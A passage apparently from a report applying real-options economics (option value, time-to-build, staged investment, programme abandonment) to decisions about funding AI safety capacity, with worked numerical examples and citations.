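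The amount of development needed to gain information also matters. Freeman assumed that any development, however little, would reveal everything, in which case a token amount is enough. Fisher and Hanemann think information may instead increase with the amount of development, so something between a token project and full development could be best.

Safety research can fit either description. When researchers test whether a model can help an attacker, they produce information about the risk without committing anyone to a standing response team or a restrictive law. The learning doesn't depend on making those larger commitments, so it is independent of them in Fisher and Hanemann's sense. But it does depend on someone doing the research, so a funder who postpones the research along with the larger commitments won't gain that information by waiting.

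In the previous section's made-up example, building now was worth 10 and waiting for a free and perfect signal was worth 18. If the signal appears only when somebody pays for such research, the funder should pay up to 8, the difference. If the research costs more, she should build now without it. The limit would be lower if the research were unreliable or finished too late for her to build.

Other questions about safety capacity may involve dependent learning. An agency may not discover whether its plan for containing a dangerous system works until it has hired people and tried it. Suppose, in the same example, that the first 3 of the total cost of 10 pays for a pilot that reveals whether the capacity will be needed, and the funder spends the other 7 only if it will be. The funder spends 3 for certain and has a 0.2 probability of gaining 93 (the prevented loss of 100 minus the other 7), so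 the plan's expected value is 15.6. That is less than the value of waiting for a free signal but considerably more than that of building everything now. The usual argument for waiting does not apply to the pilot, because paying for it is how the funder learns whether the capacity will be needed.

The same reasoning can support doing less. In a footnote to their 1986 paper, Fisher and Hanemann observe that the case for controlling a hazard is weaker if people learn about it by leaving it uncontrolled. This matters for AI because developers and regulators learn about some harms only after a system is in use. Whether dependent learning strengthens or weakens the case for early safety spending therefore depends on where the missing information will come from, which cannot be determined from the general theory.

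### Several catastrophes and one budget

A funder who is persuaded to act early on AI still has to consider pandemics, nuclear terrorism and climate change. Martin and Pindyck argue that she cannot assess these risks one at a time. Preventing a global catastrophe may cost enough, or save enough, to change how much society consumes overall, and this changes the value of every other project.

Their simplest example has two catastrophes, each certain to halve future consumption unless society prevents it. (The coefficient of risk aversion is 2, and there is no discounting.) If there were only one, society would give up at most 33 percent of its consumption, now and later, to prevent it. If the other were still going to happen, it would give up 40 percent, because people who may become poor value each remaining unit of consumption more. But it would give up only 60 percent to prevent both, rather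 than 80, because the first sacrifice makes a further one more painful.

Suppose preventing each of two catastrophes costs 35 percent of consumption. Each project passes its own cost-benefit test, because society would give up 40 percent to prevent either catastrophe alone. But welfare is highest, at −4.62, if society prevents only one, compared with −4.73 if it prevents both and −5 if it prevents neither. Society should therefore prevent exactly one, even though the two are identical.

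For the general case, Martin and Pindyck convert each project's benefit and cost into changes in utility, B and K. Benefits then add and costs multiply, so the best set of projects is the one with the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s).

Once society has decided to prevent catastrophe 1, it should also prevent catastrophe 2 only if the benefit-cost ratio B₂/K₂ is greater than 1 + B₁. This threshold is higher than the usual 1 and rises with B₁, the benefit of preventing catastrophe 1.

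Starting with the most serious risk and working down the list can lead to the wrong choice of projects. In one example, the first project has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, and two others each have a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25. The first is the best single project, with a score of 1.33. Doing all three scores 1.37, but doing only the two smaller ones scores 1.41.

Martin and Pindyck also try rough numbers for seven catastrophes, a list that does not include AI: a mega-virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. The benefits of preventing each one exceed the costs. But with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, society should prevent all of them except the climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With a coefficient of 4, it should prevent the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. The inputs for terrorism are subjective,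 and Martin and Pindyck call the figures speculative, so the example is stronger evidence that the ranking is unstable than that any particular catastrophe belongs at the top.

The argument is weaker for small programmes. Each catastrophe can be judged separately if the coefficient is exactly 1, and doing so is also nearly right if the total benefits are small compared with the economy. A safety programme that takes a tiny fraction of national income will hardly affect what society can spend on pandemics, and if its ratio of benefit to cost is very high, it would clear a raised hurdle anyway. An agency or foundation with a fixed budget still has to choose between risks, because money it spends on one is not available for the others.

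Martin and Pindyck allow one policy to reduce several risks, and then treat those risks as a bundle with a single cost. A response team that can handle both ordinary cyberattacks and AI incidents should be valued for both. Assessing it only as protection against loss of control would undervalue it.

Martin and Pindyck's planner knows how often each catastrophe occurs and chooses once, so waiting has no value in their model. A funder who could learn more over time would have some reason to keep her budget uncommitted, since she cannot move money already spent on AI safety to pandemic preparedness if the evidence changes. But if only one risk is in its critical period, she can spend on that one first and lose little by waiting to learn more about the others.

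## Models with construction delays: how lead time erodes the value of waiting

In Pindyck's examples, a firm gets its factory the day it pays for it, and a polluting country can end its emissions at once. Someone who can act that quickly loses little by waiting for news. Most real projects take years, and economists have modeled this delay in two main ways, with results that seem to contradict each other. In one model, uncertainty discourages investment even more than when building is instant, while in the other, uncertainty can bring investment forward.

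### A factory built at a limited rate

*Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (Majd and Pindyck, 1985) models a firm building a factory that costs $6 million. The firm can spend at most $1 million a year, so construction takes at least six years. The factory earns nothing until it is complete, and each year of waiting costs the firm earnings worth 6 percent of V, the market value of a completed factory. V moves unpredictably, with a volatility of 20 percent a year in the base case. The firm can halt construction and resume it later at no charge, but it cannot recover what it has spent.

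The best policy is to spend at the maximum rate whenever V is above a cutoff and nothing otherwise. Before construction starts, the cutoff is $11.02 million, while the present value of the spending is only $5.65 million. An analyst who allowed for six years of lost earnings but ignored the option to wait would start building once V reached about $8.1 million. The $2.9 million difference between the two cutoffs is the extra value the firm should require before it gives up that option.

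The cutoff falls as construction proceeds, because the money already spent is sunk. It is $9.49 million after the first year's spending, $5.21 million at the halfway point and $1.82 million when $1 million is left to spend. A firm that started when V was $11.02 million should pause if V falls to $9 million a year later, but a firm in its last year of construction should almost always finish.

Increasing volatility from 10 to 40 percent raises the initial cutoff from $9.03 million to $24.53 million. Majd and Pindyck's formula gives a smaller rise, from about $6.7 million to $15.2 million, for a factory that the firm could build instantly. Part of the difference is due to scale, since earnings lost during construction raise every cutoff. The figures are also approximate, because in the base case the method tests only values of V about 16 percent apart.

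Uncertainty discourages investment in this model because it makes waiting more valuable without making it more costly. A year's delay costs 6 percent of V regardless of how volatile V is, but the chance of avoiding a bad investment grows with volatility. Majd and Pindyck also hold V fixed when they raise the volatility, so their comparison omits any value that volatility might add to a completed factory, for instance because its owner could close it in bad years.

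### A fixed delay and the right to abandon

Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange published a different model in 1996. In it, a firm commits to the whole cost at the start, and production can begin only after a fixed number of years. The firm can abandon the project at that point if the price of its product is too low to cover running costs.

Marmer and Slade (2018), in *Investment and Uncertainty With Time to Build*, explain why uncertainty can hasten investment in this case. Suppose a copper mine takes six years to open and the price of copper doubles. A company that waited for the price to rise before starting cannot sell any copper for six years, whereas one that started earlier may be about to open. The larger the price rise, the more the company loses by having waited. If the price falls instead, the company that started early can limit its loss by abandoning the mine, however large the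 fall. Greater uncertainty therefore raises both the cost and the benefit of waiting, and either effect can be larger.

Sødal (2001), in *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags*, found that the numbers in the 1996 paper were wrong because Bar-Ilan and Strange had confused the yearly volatility of the price with the spread of possible prices at the end of the delay. Marmer and Slade describe the same error and credit Aguerrevere with an earlier correction.

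Sødal recalculated the results for a firm that pays 1 to enter the market and 1 a year to produce, with a discount rate of 2.5 percent. If the price never changed, the firm should enter at a price of 1.025, which covers the running cost and the interest on the entry cost. The table gives the price at which it should enter when the price is volatile.

| Volatility of the price (percent a year) | Entry price with no delay | Entry price with a six-year delay |
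|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.025 | 1.025 |
| 10 | 1.243 | 1.146 |
| 14 | 1.312 | 1.151 |
| 20 | 1.405 | 1.145 |
| 32 | 1.586 | 1.112 |
| 71 | 2.221 | 1.031 |
| 100 | 2.753 | 1.078 |

Without a delay, every increase in volatility makes the firm wait for a higher price before investing. With a six-year delay, the entry price peaks at a volatility of about 14 percent and then falls until volatility reaches about 71 percent, so more uncertainty hastens investment over that range. The entry price still stays above 1.025, so the firm is always more cautious than it would be if it knew the price would never change.

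Bar-Ilan and Strange reported an entry price as low as 0.960, at a volatility of about 13 percent. Sødal calculates that at that volatility the delay would have to exceed 12 years to bring the entry price below 1.025, and a delay that long is unlikely for a project that costs only as much as one year's production. He accepts their reasoning but considers such a low entry price less realistic than they claimed.

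The delay itself has a clearer effect. At a volatility of 20 percent, a firm that can build instantly should wait for a price 37 percent above 1.025, while a firm with a six-year delay should wait for one only 12 percent above it. In this example, the delay removes about two-thirds of the premium the firm requires before investing.

### Why the models disagree

The effect of uncertainty on investment depends partly on the length of the delay. In *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, Maoz (2008) simplified Bar-Ilan and Strange's model so that he could solve it algebraically. He found that uncertainty discourages investment if the delay is short. If the delay is long enough, the profit level that triggers investment first rises with uncertainty and then falls, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Lags, Convexity and the Investment-Uncertainty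 Relationship*. The longer the delay, the wider the range over which more uncertainty leads to earlier investment.

The length of the delay cannot be the whole explanation, because Majd and Pindyck's factory also takes at least six years to build. In Bar-Ilan and Strange's model, unlike Majd and Pindyck's, uncertainty can make an early start more valuable, because the firm benefits from high prices and can escape low ones. Sarkar and Zhang (2013), in *Implementation lag and the investment decision*, likewise find that the usual discouraging effects of delay and uncertainty are reversed if the project is sufficiently reversible or grows fast enough.

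Copper mining provides some evidence that the reversal happens in practice. Marmer and Slade collected the opening dates of American mines from 1835 to 1986 and assumed that a processing plant took two years to build. When copper prices were more volatile, mines were more likely to open, and companies went ahead at lower prices. Both results held in every version of the analysis. But because the data covered such a long period, they had to use imperfect proxies for some important variables. Most studies of companies' capital spending also find that uncertainty reduces it. Marmer and Slade argue that those studies mostly cover gradual spending, whereas opening a mine is an all-or-nothing decision.

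Firms can probably abandon some projects more easily than others. Marmer and Slade cite Kalamazoo, an ore body that was due to begin production in 1979 and whose status a mining database still lists as unknown. They add that companies postpone mines more often than they abandon them. A 2024 study by Glancy and co-authors found that American developers of commercial property abandoned about a third of their projects during planning but completed more than 99 percent of those that reached construction. A funder who hopes to limit her losses by cancelling a project may therefore need to do so before the main work begins.

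Delays are also uncertain, and this too can hasten investment. Jeon and Nishihara (2025), in *Certainty equivalent and uncertainty premium of time-to-build*, compare a project of uncertain length with one that always takes the average time. Finishing a year early gains the firm more, in present value, than finishing a year late loses it, because the later revenue is discounted more heavily. A firm should therefore treat an uncertain delay as slightly shorter than its average. If m is the average delay, v its variance, r the discount rate and μ the expected growth rate of revenue, the equivalent fixed delay is approximately

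m − (r − μ)v/2.

The adjustment is small for ordinary investments. With a discount rate of 8 percent and growth of 2 percent, a delay that averages five years with a standard deviation of three is equivalent to a fixed delay of about four years and nine months.

### What happens when capacity arrives too late

An electricity company is more like a funder of safety capacity than a factory owner is, because its main concern is having too little capacity. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) models a company that must meet uncertain demand. The company pays a penalty for each unit of demand it cannot supply and pays for capacity that stands idle. If a power station takes one year to build, greater uncertainty leads the company to build later but on a larger scale. If it takes eight years, greater uncertainty has much less effect, and for plausible parameter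 values it leads the company to build slightly earlier and on a smaller scale.

The company's next decision depends on its existing capacity plus everything under construction, since nothing it starts today can help before those projects are finished. Likewise, a funder considering another team of safety researchers should count the people already in training.

Even so, the electricity company can recover from a mistake. It pays the penalty until the new station opens, and the station is then useful for decades. A factory that opens two years late likewise loses two years' revenue and keeps the rest. But safety capacity finished after the harm may be worth little or nothing, like the householder's late flood barrier, so a delay can wipe out the funder's entire benefit.

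### Comparing lead time with warning lead

In the earlier made-up example, safety capacity costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100 if the risk is real, which has a probability of 0.2. Building now is worth 10. Waiting for a perfect warning is worth 18 if the funder can build instantly and nothing if a late start always fails, and most cases lie between these two.

Let p be the probability that the risk is real, B the loss that timely capacity prevents and I its cost. Let q be the chance that capacity started at the warning is ready before the harm. Suppose for now that capacity started today will certainly be ready in time, that late capacity is worthless and that there is no discounting. Building now is worth

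pB − I.

A funder who waits pays only if the risk is real, but the capacity then works only with probability q. Waiting is worth

p(qB − I),

provided that qB is at least I, so that starting at the warning is still worth the cost. Subtracting one from the other shows that building now is better if

pB(1 − q) > (1 − p)I.

The left side is the expected loss from being late, and the right side is the expected saving from not building for a risk that turns out not to be real. In the example, the condition becomes 20(1 − q) > 8, so building now is better if q is below 0.6. If q is below 0.1, a funder who has waited should not respond to the warning, because building would cost 10, which is more than the expected benefit.

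The value of q depends on the lead time, L, and on the warning lead, which varies from case to case. A simple assumption is that the harm has a constant hazard rate after the warning, meaning that it is equally likely to happen in any short period if it has not happened yet. If the average warning lead is w, the hazard rate is 1/w and the chance that the harm takes longer than L to arrive is

q = exp(−L/w).

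Setting q to 0.6 gives L = 0.51w, so building now is better if the lead time is more than about half the average warning lead.

Suppose the average warning lead is two years. If the capacity takes six months to build, q is 0.78 and waiting is worth 13.6, so the funder should wait. If it takes 18 months, q is 0.47 and waiting is worth only 7.4, compared with 10 for building now, so she should build now even though the average warning is longer than the construction time.

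The average warning lead can be misleading because a few long warnings raise it, while many warnings are short. With a constant hazard rate, 63 percent of warning leads are shorter than the average. Whatever pattern the warning leads follow, the funder in this example should wait only if she is at least 60 percent sure of having enough time. If every warning lead were exactly two years, she could safely wait with any lead time up to two years. If they were spread evenly between zero and four years, the average would still be two years, but the break-even lead time would be 1.6 years.

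### Changing the assumptions

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the constant hazard rate. The last column gives the lead time above which building now is better, as a multiple of the average warning lead.

| Version of the example | Build now if q is below | Break-even lead time ÷ average warning lead |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Probability of the risk is 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
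| Probability of the risk is 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Preventable loss is 60 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| Preventable loss is 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| One in four unreal risks sets off a false alarm | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| One in five real risks gives no warning | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Funder recovers half the cost if the risk is not real | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Late capacity prevents 30 percent of the loss | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Late capacity prevents half the loss | 0.20 | 1.61 |
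| Capacity started today has a 90 percent chance of being ready | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The size of the loss did not affect the option value when the funder could build instantly, but it matters a great deal once building takes time, because a larger loss makes it worse to start late and fail. With a loss of 1,000, the funder should wait only if the lead time is less than about 4 percent of the average warning lead, or about one month if the average warning lead is two years.

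A very low probability can offset a very large loss. If the loss stays at the original 100, building now is not worth its cost at a probability of 0.1 or below, so the funder should either wait for a warning or do nothing. If the loss instead rises as the probability falls, keeping the expected benefit at twice the cost, the break-even lead time rises a little, from 0.51w in the original example to 0.67w at a probability of 0.02. It never exceeds 0.69w, however small the probability. A less likely but larger loss with the same expected value therefore gives the funder slightly more reason to wait.

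Unreliable warnings make waiting less attractive. A false alarm leads the funder to spend money she would have saved with a perfect warning, and a missed warning leaves her with no capacity when the harm arrives. If fewer than about 56 percent of real risks give a warning, building only after a warning is worse than building now, even when construction is instant.

A funder whose capacity takes a long time to build should be willing to act on weaker evidence, because waiting for stronger evidence leaves less warning. Suppose weak evidence gives her an average of four years' warning but also appears for one in four risks that aren't real. Strong evidence gives no false alarms but only two years' warning on average. If the capacity takes a year to build, waiting for weak evidence is worth 11.6 and waiting for strong evidence is worth 10.1. If it takes a month, the values are 15.6 and 17.2,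 so waiting for strong evidence is better.

The funder has more reason to start early if she can recover part of the cost, just as the option to abandon a project favours early investment in Bar-Ilan and Strange's model. If she can recover half the cost, for example because a response team can move to other work, building now is better once the lead time exceeds 0.22w. She might also start only the slowest parts now and postpone the rest.

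The case for waiting is strongest when late capacity is still useful. If late capacity prevents at least 60 percent of the loss, waiting is at least as good as building now at any lead time. This could apply to repeated harms such as fraud or cyberattacks, where a team that misses the first cases can still help with later ones. It is much less likely to apply to a single irreversible harm. A funder should therefore consider which kind of harm each capacity is meant to prevent before deciding to delay it.

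An early start has no advantage if both starts would be late. When capacity started today is not certain to be ready, building now is better only if

pB(s − q) > (1 − p)I,

where s is the chance that today's start succeeds. If s fell to 0.5, the expected benefit of building now would only equal its cost. Some capacity may take so long to build that this is a real concern, especially if it depends on research. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) cite an estimate that a new drug takes a median of 7.3 years to go from its first human trial to marketing authorization. A research programme's lead time has to include the wait for usable results.

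Uncertainty about the lead time, with the average unchanged, favours investing sooner in Jeon and Nishihara's model of a firm, but for safety capacity it favours waiting because it makes a late start more likely to succeed. With a constant hazard rate, the chance of being ready in time, q, follows the same kind of curve as their discount factor, so finishing earlier than average raises q by more than finishing equally late lowers it. The effect is larger here because the hazard rate replaces the gap between the discount and growth rates, and an average warning lead of two years means a hazard rate of 50 percent a year.

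In practice, uncertainty often means that a project takes longer than planned. Jeon and Nishihara give the example of Olkiluoto 3, a Finnish nuclear reactor that was begun in 2005, expected to be complete in 2009 and finished in 2022. Suppose the funder plans for capacity to take six months to build, but it is equally likely to take six months or three years. With an average warning lead of two years, she would value waiting at 13.6 if she relied on the plan and at 6.3 if she used the average lead time of 21 months. The correct value is 8.0, which is less than the 10 she would gain by building now.

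## Models of staged investment and standby capacity

In the previous section, the funder either paid the full 10 for safety capacity now or paid nothing until a warning came. She could instead pay for part of it now and decide about the rest later, as in the earlier pilot example. Economists call this staged investment and describe it as an option on an option, because the first payment buys only the right to continue, which the investor can let lapse. By making the first payment, the funder may learn whether the project is worth finishing, shorten the time she needs to finish it, or both.

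### Paying for a shorter lead time

Suppose the capacity takes three years to build and the warning comes two years ahead on average. As before, the risk is real with probability 0.2, and timely capacity prevents a loss of 100. A funder who waits for the warning has only a 22 percent chance of finishing in time, so waiting is worth about 2.5, while building now is still worth 10.

Now suppose the first two and a half years of work cost only 2. If the funder pays for that work now, she will have 8 left to pay and six months left to build when the warning comes, which gives her a 78 percent chance of finishing in time. Her plan is worth about

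−2 + 0.2 × (0.78 × 100 − 8) = 12.

Between the two stages she has standby capacity, which she keeps partly ready so that she can scale it up quickly. If a warning came during the first stage, she could go straight on to the second and finish as early as if she had committed the whole 10 at the start.

Standby capacity needs upkeep, however. As before, p is the probability of the risk and B the preventable loss. Let c be the cost of the second stage, q the chance of finishing it in time after a warning, and u the present value of the upkeep. Staging is better than building everything now if

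(1 − p)c > pB(1 − q) + u.

The left side is the expected saving from not paying for the second stage if the risk is not real, which is 6.4 here. The expected loss from finishing late is 4.4, so building in full is the better choice if total upkeep exceeds about 2. Spread over ten years without discounting, that is 0.2 a year, or a tenth of the first stage's cost.

This limit assumes that finished capacity costs nothing to keep. That is nearly true of a flood barrier stored in a garage, but a complete response team must be paid every year, and its salaries probably cost more than those of a small core staff. These figures therefore understate the value of staging for capacity with high running costs.

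The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves out upkeep.

| Version of the example | Wait for the warning | Pay for the first stage, then wait | Build everything now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 2.5 | 12.0 | 10 |
| Second stage takes three months | 2.5 | 14.0 | 10 |
| Second stage takes a year | 2.5 | 8.5 | 10 |
| First stage costs 5, leaving 5 | 2.5 | 9.6 | 10 |
| Average warning lead is one year | 0 | 8.5 | 10 |
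| Probability of the risk is 0.5 | 6.2 | 32.9 | 40 |
| Probability of the risk is 0.05 | 0.6 | 1.5 | −5 |

Staging works best when the slow steps are cheap and the expensive steps are quick. With the original costs, staging is worse than building in full once the second stage takes more than about nine months. It is also worse if the risk is quite likely, because the funder will probably need the second stage anyway. If the risk is unlikely, a first stage can be worthwhile even when building in full would lose money.

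### Paying for information

After the oil embargo of 1973, American officials debated a crash programme to make liquid fuel from coal. In *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, Weitzman, Newey and Rabin thought officials should instead ask whether the fuel looked promising enough to justify further investigation, since the government did not have to decide whether to build an entire industry.

They explain the difference with a project in two stages, which cost K₁ and K₂. Its expected reward is R, and the results of the first stage will raise or lower that figure by σ₁, with equal probability. A government that had to commit itself to both stages at once should go ahead only if R is greater than K₁ + K₂. But a government that would stop after bad results should begin if

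R + σ₁ > 2K₁ + K₂.

K₁ counts twice because the government pays it for certain but has only an even chance of reaching the second stage. If σ₁ is large enough, the first stage is worth funding even though the project as a whole looks unprofitable.

Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, extend this to a project that the funder reviews continuously. The benefits arrive only if she completes every stage. At any moment she expects a benefit of μ, with a standard deviation of σ (a measure of how far off that estimate might be), and a remaining cost of C. She should continue as long as

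C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ],

where Y is normally distributed with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The right side is the average of all the values of Y that are at least as large as μ. It increases with both μ and σ, so greater uncertainty justifies continuing with a less promising project.

If the remaining cost is 10, for example, a funder who had to commit to the whole project would want an expected benefit of at least 10. Under Roberts and Weitzman's rule, the minimum is 7.9 if σ is 5 and 3.0 if σ is 10. If σ is 20, she should continue even if she expects a benefit of −10. She would never accept a negative benefit, because she would stop before the end if she still expected one.

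The simple formula depends on σ falling in proportion to the remaining cost. Roberts and Weitzman made this assumption partly because economists knew little about how research reduces uncertainty. One economist had suggested that uncertainty falls faster than the remaining cost, and another that it often falls more slowly. Early spending is worth more if the first stages of research settle most of the important questions, but nobody has established whether they do in safety research.

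Weitzman and colleagues applied the rule to a $10 billion programme of three to five full-sized fuel plants, each using a different process. They concluded that the government should start if it expected the fuel to cost no more than $11 a barrel above imported oil in 1990, although an industry with such costs would lose money. They estimated the gap in 1980 at $14. Under plausible forecasts of rising oil prices, the gap would narrow enough, so they recommended starting the programme and dropping it if the estimates worsened or failed to improve for some time. If the government could stop only after spending the whole subsidy, the acceptable gap would be less than half as large. The figures for cost and uncertainty came partly from conversations with energy specialists, so the recommendation is less persuasive than the method.

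The first stage of a safety programme can provide information in the same way. Suppose the funder thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the capacity in the running example can be made to work. Building everything now would then be worth −2. If the first stage still costs 2 and also shows whether the capacity will work, staging is worth 3.6, because she can drop the project after a bad result and keep it on standby after a good one.

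The distinction between dependent and independent learning also applies to costs. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, separates "technical uncertainty", which a firm can resolve only by building, from uncertainty about the prices of labour and materials, which change even if the firm does not build. In his example of technical uncertainty, a project pays $2.80 once completed. The first phase costs $1, and there is an even chance that the project will then need a second phase costing $4. The expected cost is $3, so the project looks like a loss. But the firm can abandon the project if the second phase turns out to be necessary, which makes starting worth $0.40.

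Uncertainty about outside prices favours delay, as in Pindyck's factory example, because a firm that waits can decide not to build if the news is bad. An agency planning to contain dangerous AI systems can reduce some of its uncertainty by running a trial, but the price of computing and the abilities of next year's models will change regardless of the result. It therefore has reason to try its plan on a small scale now and put off buying most of the equipment.

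### A model of firms that pilot AI

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a similar choice for businesses adopting AI, over two periods. A firm can install an AI system throughout its operations now, run a limited pilot, or wait. If it installs the system now, it earns money at once, but the system will capture only part of the improvement in later AI models. If it runs a pilot, it earns nothing yet but becomes better at using AI, and it can decide on full installation after seeing the next generation of models. If it waits, it spends nothing but learns nothing about its own operations.

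A pilot is better than waiting if the skill it builds adds more to the expected value of the later decision than the pilot costs. Uncertainty about future models also makes waiting more valuable, so it does not by itself justify a pilot. In one numerical case, a pilot costing 0.12 has a net value of 0.117, compared with 0.014 for waiting and −0.098 for immediately installing a system that captures 20 percent of later improvements. If the system captured 80 percent, installing it now would be the best choice, with a net value of 0.358. With slower expected progress in AI, the same pilot would have a net value of −0.103.

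Tewari chose these numbers for illustration. The model treats learning as a known increase in skill, so the firm cannot discover from the pilot that the whole idea is bad. The firm can also install its system immediately in the second period, so the model leaves out lead times. Tewari works at an investment firm that specializes in AI and may hold investments that the subject affects.

The model's most useful point for safety funders is that some of what a pilot produces stays useful longer than the rest. A polished demonstration built around one AI model may be worthless a year later, while experience in measuring errors and preparing data can carry over to the next AI model. Similarly, safety tests may become obsolete, but the people who write them can apply their experience to later models.

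### Which kinds of safety capacity can be kept on standby

Incident plans are probably the easiest kind of capacity to stage. An agency can decide in advance who may order a shutdown, agree on contacts at the AI companies and cloud providers, and hold an exercise once or twice a year. These steps take time to negotiate but don't cost much, and they leave mainly quick tasks for the emergency. The exercises have to be repeated because staff leave and companies change their systems.

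A retained evaluation team also shortens the lead time, since a few experienced people can train and supervise others. It costs more to keep than a plan, and it must keep testing models between warnings or it would soon fall behind. But regular testing is useful in itself and may provide the warning the funder is waiting for. Much of the money spent on the team's salaries therefore pays for current work and should not count as upkeep.

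A legislature can pass a law giving regulators a power they can use only after a specified condition is met, such as an official finding that a model can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. The slow work of legislating is then done before an emergency. An unused power costs the government almost nothing, though companies may spend money preparing for it, and a badly drafted trigger could allow its use too early or too late. The arrangement also depends on the evaluation team, which would judge whether the condition has been met.

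Large numbers of skilled researchers are much harder to hold in reserve. A funder can't partly train people and keep them waiting until she needs them, because they will take other jobs or expect a full salary. She can pay for a smaller group that could teach a larger one, but the newcomers would still need time to learn. The first-stage cost and the remaining lead time may both be too large for staging to help.

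Research results are even harder to keep partly finished and complete on demand. A funder cannot count on finishing a partly developed method for detecting deceptive models within six months, because the last step may fail. Early research can show which approaches deserve more money, as in Roberts and Weitzman's model, but it does not guarantee that the second stage will be short. For safeguards that must be built into computer chips or data centres, finishing the design early does little to shorten the lead time if most of the cost and delay come from installation.

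Governments have paid vaccine makers for standby capacity on the same principle, so there is some experience of what keeping it ready involves.

### Whether anyone will stop the programme

All these calculations assume that the funder will stop when she should. Adner and Levinthal (2004) argue in *What Is Not a Real Option* that organizations often don't. In their view, dividing a large payment into small ones protects an investor only if she can and will abandon the project when the results are bad.

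Unlike a financial option, a research project usually has no market price or expiry date, and its managers can always try to improve it by changing the design or looking for another use. Missing a target shows only that the project did not succeed with the time and money it had. Adner and Levinthal call this the "impossibility of proving failure". They add that an executive with many projects can bear to drop one, while the manager of that project may lose her position. At one technology company, managers kept a "death row" of projects that survived after the company had formally decided to end them.

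Their article is a theoretical argument supported by earlier research and a few conversations, so it doesn't show how often projects continue after they stop being useful. In the running example, staging was worth 3.6 when the capacity had a 40 percent chance of working. That falls to 1.2 if the funder spends the other 8 in half the cases where the first stage shows that the capacity won't work. If she spends it in more than three-quarters of those cases, she should not have started.

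AI safety programmes may be especially hard to end, although a common argument for funding them early is that a research programme is easier to stop than to start. Once people earn their living from a programme, they have reason to defend it, and outsiders may lack the expertise to judge their claims. The funder also faces a second version of Adner and Levinthal's problem, because researchers can say that the danger has not appeared yet as well as that a method needs more time, and either claim may be true.

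It can still make sense to continue a programme that one would not start today. Adner (2007), in *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes*, describes "rational escalation" after an organization has sunk money into a project, and Majd and Pindyck's half-built factory showed why it can occur. In the original standby example, suppose upkeep has a present value of 1. The funder should prefer the first stage to waiting only if the probability of the risk is above about 5 percent. Once she has paid for the first stage, with the same upkeep still to come, she should keep it unless the probability falls below about 2 percent. An auditor who saw her continue at 3 percent could not tell from that alone whether she had good reasons or was just reluctant to stop.

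Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to set limits in advance. A funder can specify milestones, a deadline and a narrow purpose, and agree to stop if the project does not meet them. However, strict limits also lead funders to discard useful discoveries. A team that fails to build a reliable test for deception might find a good way to detect cyberattacks, and a manager who follows the original rule would close the project anyway.

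McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, regard such rules as only one way of making projects easier to end. They object that a rule written at the start reflects what the organization knew then, although the first stage is meant to teach it more. They list other practices, including public limits on spending, regular reviews, and giving the decision to stop to someone other than the person who started the project. They cite a study of the baggage system at Denver's airport, in which managers changed course by recognizing a problem, re-examining their plan, looking for alternatives and then arranging an exit, rather than by simply applying a test set beforehand.

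McGrath and colleagues attribute several famous business failures to managers applying options reasoning with too little discipline. That defence makes the theory hard to fault, since any project that ran too long can be blamed on poor management. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *Real options and real tradeoffs*, replied that their critics were treating a strategic tradeoff as a mere problem of implementation. They seem to be right, because a funder who gives managers more freedom to pursue unexpected discoveries also gives them more reasons to continue a project.

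Some public agencies give their staff the power to stop projects. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020), a study of risk management in public research funding, reports that most public programmes intervene very little after making grants, but that staff at ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for advanced energy research, can abandon a project or change its budget and timetable. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* reports that a manager can quickly end a project that fails to progress. This arrangement separates the person who decides from the people whose work is at stake, though it relies more on the manager's judgement than on a fixed rule.

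A safety funder could adopt a similar separation and add an end date, so that the programme closes unless an outside panel votes to renew it. She could still renew it every time unless she had given somebody else the final decision. The date could also fall at a bad moment. If the funder in the original example closes her standby capacity while the risk still has a probability of 0.2, she loses about 11.5 in expected value, because she would have to start again with a three-year lead time. Keeping it for an unnecessary year might cost 0.2. Strict rules therefore make more sense for the second stage, where a mistaken decision to go ahead wastes 8, than for a small standby team.

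## Economic models of releasing AI while its harms are still being learned

In the examples so far, the funder chose how much safety capacity to build but could not affect when AI arrived. A government might also slow the development or release of AI until people know more about its harms. Several economists have modeled how fast AI should be developed or released. Their results depend on things that safety capacity would provide, such as the ability to withdraw a harmful system or to find its faults before release. A different group of models directly addresses how much safety capacity to build.

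### Why adoption might start slowly

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have harmful uses. If it does, a "disaster" occurs at an unknown date, and every sector still using the technology afterwards suffers damage in proportion to how good the technology has become. For instance, a better tool for writing disinformation does more harm. Some sectors also cannot switch back to the old technology. Schools that rely on chatbots, for example, may be unable to remove them even after it is clear that students are learning less.

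People begin by assigning a probability µ to the disaster happening. If it is coming, it arrives at a constant hazard rate λ, so each year without a disaster makes people more optimistic, and µ falls at the rate λµ(1 − µ). Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same speed regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology.

Let Q_O and Q_N be the output a sector gets from the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N their growth rates, and ρ the discount rate. Let η be the chance that a sector cannot switch back, and δ the damage per unit of Q_N. In the simplest version, a sector should switch when

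Q_N − Q_O > µλη[Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

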